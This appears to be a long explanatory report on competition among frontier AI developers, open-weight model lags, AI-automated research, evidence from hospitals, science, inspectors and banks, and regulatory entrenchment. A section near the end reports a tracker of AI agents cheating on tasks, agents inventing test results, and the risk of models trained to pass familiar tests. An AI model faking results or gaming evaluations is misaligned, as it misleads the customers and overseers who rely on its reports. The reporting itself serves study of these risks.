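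The five add up to about 6.1 million AI chips, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million that were probably running at the time. For now, many chips remain outside the frontier laboratories, running recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else.

Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train, but the final training run costs less than its reputation suggests. At the rental prices used earlier for California's threshold, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that. A very rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $700 million at the same prices.

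Developers spend more on finding out what to train than on training the final model. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments, and every developer also needs compute to serve its customers. Between July and September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

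### How far apart the models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Earlier in the year a gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months, so the leaders are probably within a few months of one another. The top position also changes hands often, and in October an older Claude model shared it with Astra.

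*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, to measure the lag for open-weight models. For each one, it measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
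| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend towards zero in the lag. They also slightly understate how far behind open models are, because the lag grows every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May, which may be closer to what users experience.

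The best open-weight model is Chinese. The best American one, Ergo, matches a closed model that was 177 days old on 3 December. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. That size shows that Mistral could pay for a big model, but it is weak evidence of how good the model is.

Open models are further behind in some skills than in others. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open model at hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months. On a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, the lag was about seven months.

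A model can be dangerous even when better ones exist. In an offline experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome.

### The models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons measure the lag from the day a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Ergo matches Claude Fable 5, which went on sale on 9 June. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, on 7 April, and must have had it for some time before that. If Mythos Preview would have scored about as well as Fable 5, Ergo was at least 240 days behind on 3 December, rather than 177.

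Moonshot and Amazon presumably have unreleased models too, so the gap between the best unreleased models could be larger or smaller than the gap between public ones. People who fear exclusive access should care most about the unreleased gap, but there is less data on it.

### Why the leaders may stay ahead

A developer pays for research once, however many customers it has. If the research costs $10 billion a year, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, and one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. Marciniak describes the resulting loop, in which more compute leads to better models, better models attract more customers, and the revenue from those customers pays for more compute.

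Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, even though the best Chinese model is only three months behind.

Money matters more when chips and power are scarce. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in 2025. A university could not afford such a deal. The deal also shows that owning chips doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier, since xAI rented its data centre to a company that had a better use for it.

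In a simple hypothetical from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 percent within five.

Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's AI compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total, so they could not sustain fourfold growth for long. Companies are already investing nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, about 3 percent of US output, and would have to more than double that every year to maintain the pace. The leaders could end up with nearly all the compute just as it stopped giving them faster progress.

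Access to data may also favour early entrants. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier study by Korinek and Vipra, cites an estimate that 79 percent of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. A newcomer today can collect less free text than OpenAI could, while Google and Meta have vast collections of their own.

### When AI does the research

A more lasting lead could come from AI that helps to build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, so it is better evidence of a steep rise than of the exact share.

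The amount of code shipped is a much worse guide to the speed of research. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Infobae reported, citing the company's securities filing, that the figure was over 45 times by the third quarter. Anthropic's research is very unlikely to have become more than five times as fast in three months.

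Even if people would otherwise have had to do all of the 26 percent, and Claude did it instantly, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, so research could go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI did 90 percent of the work, the limit would be ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, when people were doing only a small part of the work.

Published lags are slow to show that a leader is pulling away. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, and its AI then makes its research 1.5 times as fast while its rival continues at the old pace. After a year the leader has made 18 months' worth of progress and the rival 12, so the lead has grown from three months to nine, measured by how long the rival would need to reach the leader's current level. But the leader passed the rival's current level only six months ago, so a measure like Raschka's would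 show a lag of six months.

The gap in ability between a leader and a rival can grow even if the time lag stays the same. Suppose the rival gets every speed-up three months after the leader, so it always stays three months behind. Once research runs at four times its old pace, those three months contain what used to be a year's progress. A short lead could become an enormous one this way, as Davidson and colleagues fear.

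Two things could keep the strongest AI from staying in a few hands. Developers sell access to their AI, so a rival can use the leader's model for its own research unless the leader keeps its best model to itself. Research also needs experiments, and the supply of chips to run them doesn't grow tenfold when an AI proposes ten times as many ideas. Anthropic wrote in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that AI could not yet design its successor alone and that reaching that point was not inevitable.

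There is a little evidence of acceleration. Fable 5.2 scored higher than predicted by the trend before GPT-6 Astra, though Bogaart and colleagues rightly call it "just one data point".

### How rivals catch up

Better methods let followers match a leader's earlier results with much less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August with about eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 had scored 147 that July with more than eighty times as much as Kimi K2.5. The compute estimates for the two American models are speculative, but the difference is too large to be only an error.

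Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Followers benefit from these algorithms only if they learn about them. A leader that could keep its methods secret would need less compute than its followers to reach the same capabilities, and would have compute left over.

So far, developers have not been able to keep their advances secret for long. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which one developer moves ahead with an advance, and others then work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that started it. This is consistent with Raschka's uneven lags, because the leaders kept improving while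 open models caught up with that first model.

One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves the developer much of the work of discovering how to produce such answers. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University made a chatbot called Alpaca by training Meta's smallest Llama model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600.

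Distillation is easy to overrate. Later in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much better than its knowledge. A distiller also needs access to the stronger model, so distillation shortens the lag behind publicly available models but not behind those a developer uses only internally.

People carry knowledge between companies too. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, it offered researchers enormous pay. Hiring like this spreads ideas mainly among companies that can afford it.

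Any developer can use published research. When DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, it also described how it had trained the model to reason, so other developers didn't have to guess. But if AI does most of the research, fewer people will know how the best models work, and fewer will be able to take that knowledge elsewhere or want to publish it. Automating research would then widen the leaders' advantage and also make it harder for others to catch up.

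### The argument that small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* goes further and argues that even a developer whose budget never grows will come close to the leader. Gundlach and colleagues start from an estimate of how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as training compute rises:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of operations. No amount of compute can bring the error below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Returns diminish steeply, since halving the error above 1.7 takes about 87 times as much compute.

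Both developers start with $1,000, which bought a frontier model in 2017. Hardware gets 1.4 times better each year and algorithms 2.8 times better, so every dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective compute as the year before. The "meek" developer still spends $1,000. The leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. The formula then gives these results:

| Years from start | Leader's spending | Leader's loss | Meek model's loss | Gap |
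|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader's model is already close to the lowest loss it can reach. After ten years, the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the meek developer for a model that is only slightly better at predicting text. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap starts to shrink after about ten years.

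The result depends heavily on the meek developer getting every new algorithm as soon as the leader does. If it got only the better hardware, the gap after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. The argument is therefore much weaker if leaders can keep their methods secret.

A small difference in loss can also make a large difference in usefulness. If one model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent, the first will complete a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and the second 13 percent. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task has more steps. In a contest such as hacking, a slightly stronger side may win nearly every time, as a slightly faster runner does.

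The floor may not exist for the abilities that matter most. It comes from the predictability of human text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which can teach skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model holds in such cases, and Kaplan's point that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning supports that doubt.

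Their evidence from real models is mixed. By 2025, the best model costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best model at any price. But when they compared models by size, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap looked constant or was growing. Cheap access to strong models seems to be spreading faster than the ability to build them. That helps customers, but they still depend on someone continuing to sell them access.

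The argument is more convincing about fixed levels of ability than about who is ahead. If some level of hacking skill is dangerous, cheaper training will eventually bring it within many people's reach, even if the leader has moved on to something better. Access limits then delay this by a few years, a period Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window". Careful organisations could use that time to develop safety procedures, but a small group could also use it to accumulate power.

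### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) reduces the future of the market to how much money it takes to build a competitive model and how interchangeable the models are. These two questions give four scenarios, each of which would produce different observable signs. Gahntz is a senior fellow at Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, but writes in a personal capacity.

| Scenario | Capital needed | Models | Likely structure | Signs to look for |
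|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Low | Interchangeable | Many developers; applications earn more | Small entrants match the leaders and prices approach running costs |
| Brent Crude AI | High | Interchangeable | A few giant producers of nearly the same thing | Customers switch freely, but no newcomers arrive |
| Specialized Frontiers | Low | Different | Separate leaders in separate fields | Small firms with private data stay ahead in their own field |
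| Big AI | High | Different | A few companies lead almost everywhere | Lags lengthen and the best models keep a high price |

In all four, the companies that supply chips and compute do well. Only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the frontier developers, which gives their investors a reason to hope for concentration.

The market at the end of 2026 looks most like Big AI, with some features of Brent Crude AI. Setting the frontier costs billions, and the low revenue of Chinese developers suggests that customers don't regard a model three months behind as a full substitute, though lower prices and distrust of Chinese suppliers may explain part of the revenue gap. But the leaders' scores are close, and Moonshot gets near them with far less money. Matching the previous frontier costs much less than setting the next one, so the capital barrier depends on which a developer is trying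 to do.

Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes replacing a single market share figure with a dashboard of six measures: market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in rank, switching, and access to essential inputs. Entry and access to inputs show whether capital is a barrier. Switching and the price premium for the best model show whether customers think the models are interchangeable. She expects the weight of each measure to vary between technologies and over time.

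Even a full dashboard could fail to show a concentration of capability. In Generic AI, customers might have dozens of similar models to choose from while one developer kept a much stronger one for its own research. To detect this, outsiders would need to know when each internal model first reached a given score, how much of the research AI was doing, and how much compute the research used. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will monitor measures such as the last two. If AI's share of the research kept rising while the delay between internal use and public release grew, a developer whose public models were three months ahead could have a much larger lead internally.

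## What other industries and AI itself show about competition and safety

The number of leading AI developers matters for safety partly because rivalry may change how carefully each one works. The race models predict that it will, but nobody has measured the quantities they depend on. Economists have measured how competition affected quality in several other industries. Competition seems to have saved lives in some hospitals and led vehicle inspectors to break the law. There is much less evidence from AI developers.

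### English hospitals under two sets of rules

England has tried competition between hospitals twice. In the 1990s, local health authorities and some family doctors bought care for their patients and negotiated prices with hospitals. They knew what each hospital charged and how long its patients waited, but the government didn't publish figures comparing patient deaths between hospitals until 1999.

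Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, compared about 200 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run English hospitals. They measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients aged 50 and over who died in hospital within 30 days of an emergency admission, averaged over three years from 1995. They measured competition mainly by the number of trusts within half an hour's drive, relative to the population there. The average death rate was 19 percent. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised the death rate by 0.9 percentage points, or about three more deaths a year at a hospital with 320 such admissions.

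This study compared areas over a single period, so death rates could have been higher in competitive areas for other reasons. Many of those areas are inner cities, where people are poorer and sicker. Propper and her colleagues allowed for patients' age and sex and for local unemployment, but could not rule out every such difference. *Competition and quality*, a later study by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, used changes in competition over time. It also found that competition raised heart-attack deaths, while shortening waiting times, apparently because hospitals improved the aspects of care that buyers could see and neglected the others.

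In 2006 the government tried again, requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. Hospitals received a fixed price for each type of treatment, and patients could look up information about quality online. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of hospitals' percentage market shares. Four equal hospitals score 2,500 (4 × 25²), and a monopoly scores 10,000.

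Heart-attack death rates were higher where hospitals faced more competition before the reform, but lower there afterwards. A 10 percent fall in the index went with a 2.46 percent fall in the death rate, which would take the average from 13.2 to about 12.9 percent. Hospitals did not spend more. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect when they ran the same comparison on 2001 and 2003, before the reform, so the gap was probably not already opening.

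The improvement was small in practice, because the index fell by less than 3 percent on average. Giving more weight to hospitals with more heart-attack patients cut the estimate by about 45 percent. The version published in 2013 estimates a larger benefit, $479 million a year compared with $335 million in the working paper, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

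The measure is also odd because people having a heart attack go where the ambulance takes them, so hospitals were not competing for these patients. The result makes sense only if competition for other patients improved the whole hospital. *Competition in health care* (Propper, 2018) describes some evidence that it did. Governments avoid closing hospitals in marginal constituencies, so hospitals near those constituencies have more rivals for reasons unrelated to their quality. Researchers found that these hospitals were better managed, and that better-managed hospitals had better clinical results.

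Other studies reviewed by Propper are less encouraging. One found that the second reform made no difference to patients' own reports of how they fared after hip and knee replacements, and another found that quality, measured by readmissions, got worse. Two studies of heart surgery had conflicting results on deaths. A critic writing for the Health Foundation thought competition might have "a marginal benefit" at best. Modest gains in some kinds of care seem likely, but the title *Death by Market Power* overstates the evidence.

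### Why the price rule may have mattered

Suppose a treatment costs a hospital £2,500 and the government pays £3,000 for it. The hospital cannot attract patients by charging less, but it makes £500 on each extra patient, so it has a reason to spend part of that on better care. If buyers negotiate prices instead, a hospital that cuts its costs to £2,300 by employing fewer nurses can underbid its rivals, and the buyer sees the saving but not the extra deaths that result from the cut.

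American evidence partly supports this explanation. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, also pays hospitals fixed prices, and most studies of it find fewer heart-attack deaths where hospitals face more competition. However, a study of Los Angeles found more of these deaths where competition was greater.

Published information may have mattered as much as fixed prices. England introduced both at about the same time, along with patient choice and more private providers, and Propper says nobody can yet tell how much each contributed.

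Reducing the number of hospitals did not help either. Between 1997 and 2005 the government merged many of them, and the typical local market went from seven hospitals to five. Clinical results, waiting times and productivity did not improve, and the merged hospitals' finances got worse. The mergers were not meant to slow down a race, so they are weak evidence about a single AI project, but they illustrate that losing rivals does not by itself make an organisation more careful.

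### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than later teams. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures in a public database that records how well each one fits the experimental data. They used facts known before anyone had solved a structure, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to estimate how many citations the structure was likely to attract.

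They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of expected citations with those at the 10th. Scientists were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race for the more promising structures, from a base of about 6 percent. Scientists also finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might simply be harder to study. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that were tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. These groups' work was also of lower quality for more important proteins, but the drop was smaller. The difference suggests that competition accounted for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviation drop in quality.

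Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, who imagined having early results for a project. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing said they would submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. They also planned slightly fewer checks, which lowered an index of care by 3.4 percent. Scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks, so the real effect could be larger.

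Racing lowered the quality of structures in this database even though anyone can look that quality up. Published quality information seems to have helped in hospitals because those with better results could attract more patients. It does much less when finishing first is itself rewarded. A public safety score for AI models would have the same weakness if customers and investors cared mostly about which developer released a new ability first.

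Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which cost about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. That is a lot of waste, although other scientists could at least correct the work.

### Inspectors and raters who please their customers

Many American drivers must have their cars' emissions tested at private garages. Customers value a garage that will pass a car that should fail, but doing so is illegal and the car's pollution harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

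Bennett and colleagues argue that this happens especially when garages cannot compete freely on price. In the hospital studies, fixed prices probably helped. These findings are consistent because businesses that can't compete on price compete on whatever else their customers want. Patients want to survive, which the public also wants for them, while drivers want a certificate even if their cars should fail the test.

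Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of the industry that compared actual emissions with the strictness of standards and the number of similar cars available to buyers. The study linked stronger competition to more cheating.

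Credit ratings raise a similar problem, because the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to challenge them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch expanded, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched investors' view of risk less closely and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

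Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute this. They argue that Fitch may have grown most in industries whose companies deserved higher ratings anyway. After accounting for differences between industries, they found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The emissions study is therefore better evidence that competition can corrupt a judgement that the customer pays for.

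### The unsettled case of banks

Economists have argued for more than 30 years about whether competition makes banks more likely to fail. In 1990 Michael Keeley proposed that competition makes banks reckless by reducing their future profits, which the owners lose if the bank fails. Suppose a gamble gives a bank an even chance of earning $10 million or going bankrupt. Deposit insurance repays the depositors, so the owners lose only the bank's future profits. If those are worth $20 million, the gamble has an expected gain of $5 million and an expected loss of $10 million, and the owners refuse it. If competition has reduced the future profits to $5 million, the expected loss is only $2.5 million, and the owners accept. Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

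John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò reached the opposite conclusion in 2005 by considering how borrowers respond to interest rates. Suppose a business borrows $100,000 and can choose a safe project that returns $120,000, or a risky one that returns $130,000 half the time and otherwise nothing. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the owner with $15,000 and the risky one with $12,500 on average, because a bankrupt borrower repays nothing. At 15 percent, the figures are $5,000 and $7,500, so the owner chooses the risky project. A bank with few rivals can charge higher interest, so it may end up with riskier loans. In a later study with Abu Jalal, they found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, in the United States and across 134 other countries.

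Both mechanisms can operate at once. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out in 2010 that lower interest rates make borrowers safer but leave banks with less income to cover the loans that default. In their model, adding banks to a concentrated market can reduce bank failures at first and then increase them.

Of the two arguments, Keeley's applies more directly to AI, because a developer that expects large profits for years has more to lose from a disaster than one that may soon run out of money. Boyd and De Nicolò's argument has no obvious counterpart in AI, because making a model cheaper does not make its users more careful.

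### What AI developers have done under pressure

Developers have shortened some of their tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners. It launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

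That reply may be partly true. AI agents can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team weeks, so the length of testing is a poor measure of its quality. It would be more useful to know which tests a developer dropped and which problems it later found that those tests would have caught. Every frontier developer also cares about being first, so nobody can make a comparison like the one Hill and Stein made with the publicly funded groups.

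Developers' written policies are clearer evidence, because several of them mention rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risk has changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of the measures it describes may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a comparable clause.

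A reasonable argument for these clauses is that withholding dangerous help protects few people if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. But each developer judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and does so while losing customers to that rival. If every developer has such a clause, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their rules.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral 2023 commitment not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company promised more transparency about risks and said it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. This is the most direct evidence that rivalry weakened a safety policy, because a senior executive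 gave competition as the reason. It does not show that Anthropic's models became more dangerous as a result.

Developers have also adopted practices that a rival introduced. Anthropic published its first policy linking safeguards to dangerous abilities in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. This looks like the race to the top that Amodei describes, though governments were also pressing for these policies then. Exceptions can spread along with a policy, as the companies' later clauses about rivals show.

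Some of the practices that spread were burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections against biological weapons to Claude Opus 4, including filters that sometimes block legitimate researchers. Two months later, OpenAI introduced similar protections for its ChatGPT agent. Each company was applying its own policy to a more capable model, so OpenAI may have added them even without Anthropic's example. That summer the two companies also tested each other's models and published the results, which a sole developer could not have done.

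### Cheating rates in December 2026

In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they receive. It covers 25 scenarios, and the results differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
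| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All these developers compete with one another, so the table doesn't show what a developer would do without rivals. An optimist could credit competition with producing a model that hardly ever cheats, and a pessimist could blame it for pushing two others onto the market that cheat more than half the time.

The two Google models are almost 55 percentage points apart, although Google faced much the same rivals with both. Training, size, age or intended use could explain that gap, as well as the differences between companies. A different set of 25 scenarios might also change the order.

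If Gray Swan ran comparable tests for several years, researchers could check whether a developer's models cheat more when released soon after a rival's, or whether cheating rates change when a new competitor enters. The tests would have to stay partly secret, because a developer could train a model to behave well in familiar scenarios, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars for laboratory tests.

The tracker may also change the cheating rates it measures. An agent that fakes a result hurts the customer who asked for it, so a low cheating rate becomes a selling point once customers can compare rates. In that respect, publishing the rates is like publishing hospital death rates.

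### Which conditions hold for AI

AI pricing resembles English hospital pricing in the 1990s more than after 2006. Developers set their own prices, which customers can compare in seconds, but much of what makes a model safe is hard to see. Competition should therefore improve price, speed and ability more reliably than resistance to attack. Fixing the price of AI would not necessarily make it safer, because developers would compete harder on other things, including fewer refusals for some customers.

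Whether a safeguard survives competition depends largely on whether it protects the customer or other people. A customer whose coding agent invents test results will look for a better one, as a patient looks for better care. But a customer who wants help breaking into a company's network will look for a more permissive model, much as a driver with a polluting car looks for a lenient emissions inspector. Most customers don't want that kind of help, but they may still leave a model whose filters keep blocking innocent requests.

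Racing can lower quality even when second place is worth a good deal. In a companion study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a protein's structure were only about 2.5 percent less likely to publish and received roughly 20 percent fewer citations. That moderate penalty was apparently enough to make scientists hurry. AI developers may still rush too, even though they can earn billions from models a few months behind the best.

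These studies are least useful for judging irreversible harm. Biologists could redo a poor experiment, and the government could change the rules for hospitals after seeing the results. Economists could detect the effects only because the failures were frequent and mostly small, spread among thousands of patients and millions of cars. The effects were often modest, such as a change of 0.9 percentage points in a death rate of 19 percent. A similar change in the chance of a catastrophe would matter a great deal, but nobody could measure it in advance.

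## Do safety rules protect large developers from rivals?

Competition does little to protect people who are not a company's customers, so governments may need safety rules to protect them. But those rules can also protect established firms from rivals, whether or not anyone intended it, an effect called entrenchment. Some critics say that protecting those firms is the rules' entire purpose. When the Trump administration called the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", as Law360 reported, it was accusing them of using safety to keep competitors out.

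### Three claims that need different evidence

This accusation often combines three claims, and a person could accept one while rejecting the others.

The mildest claim is that safety rules cost small firms a larger share of their income. That can be true even if every large company opposed the rules. Economists can test this by looking at what firms spend on compliance and whether small firms leave the market, or stop entering it, after a rule takes effect.

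A stronger claim is that large firms shape the rules in their own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Lobbying records and leaked drafts are the best evidence of capture, especially if they show a company proposing provisions that help it and do nothing for safety. A company's support for a rule it could easily afford to follow isn't enough to show capture.

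The most serious claim is that companies invent or exaggerate dangers to obtain such rules. Because this is an accusation of dishonesty, it needs evidence such as internal messages in which executives dismiss a risk they call serious in public. Evidence from outside the companies that the danger is real would count against the claim.

A company can profit from a rule and still sincerely support it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that two groups gain when a state bans alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists want the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers want it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. An AI developer can have both kinds of motive, sincerely fearing the technology and also welcoming the burden that compliance paperwork puts on a rival.

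### How a fixed cost affects small firms

If complying with a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, a firm with annual revenue of $10 million would spend 50 percent of it on compliance, while a firm with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent. The small firm would spend a thousand times as large a share of its revenue on the same work.

For frontier developers, training cost may be a better comparison than revenue. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A start-up that can raise that much can probably raise another $5 million for compliance, since it adds less than 4 percent to the bill. As models get cheaper to train, the same compliance cost becomes a much bigger obstacle. On the estimates in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $9 million in two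 years, and $5 million of compliance would then add more than 50 percent to the bill.

Some costs of safety rules rise with a company's size. Monitoring customers for misuse costs more for a company with a billion users than for one with a thousand, and fines can be set as a share of turnover. But delay is often harder on small firms. During a three-month test, Google still has income from its other products, while a start-up with six months' cash would use up half of it.

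### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The closest precedent that economists have measured is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018. It restricts what organisations may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, audience measurement and similar tools before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. Within a week, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share.

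Compliance costs may not be the main reason. A website can be held responsible for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so its owner has reason to drop an obscure vendor and keep a well-known one. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a much larger effect on apps. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. Nobody can predict which new apps will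 be hits, so halving the number of launches probably prevents some successful ones.

That figure leaves out whatever people gained in privacy, and some of the vanished apps may have handled data in ways the law aimed to stop. There was also no large group of similar apps clearly unaffected by the law to use as a comparison, because the Play Store is global and the law applied to any developer with European users. Other changes in the store at the time could therefore explain part of the fall.

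The GDPR is more like a rule for everyone who builds a product with AI than a rule for the few companies that train frontier models. One person can make an app for almost nothing, so even a modest legal bill can deter them. The studies are therefore a serious warning against applying heavy safety duties to every small company that adapts an open-weight model, but they are much weaker evidence about how such duties would affect a company spending $140 million on a training run.

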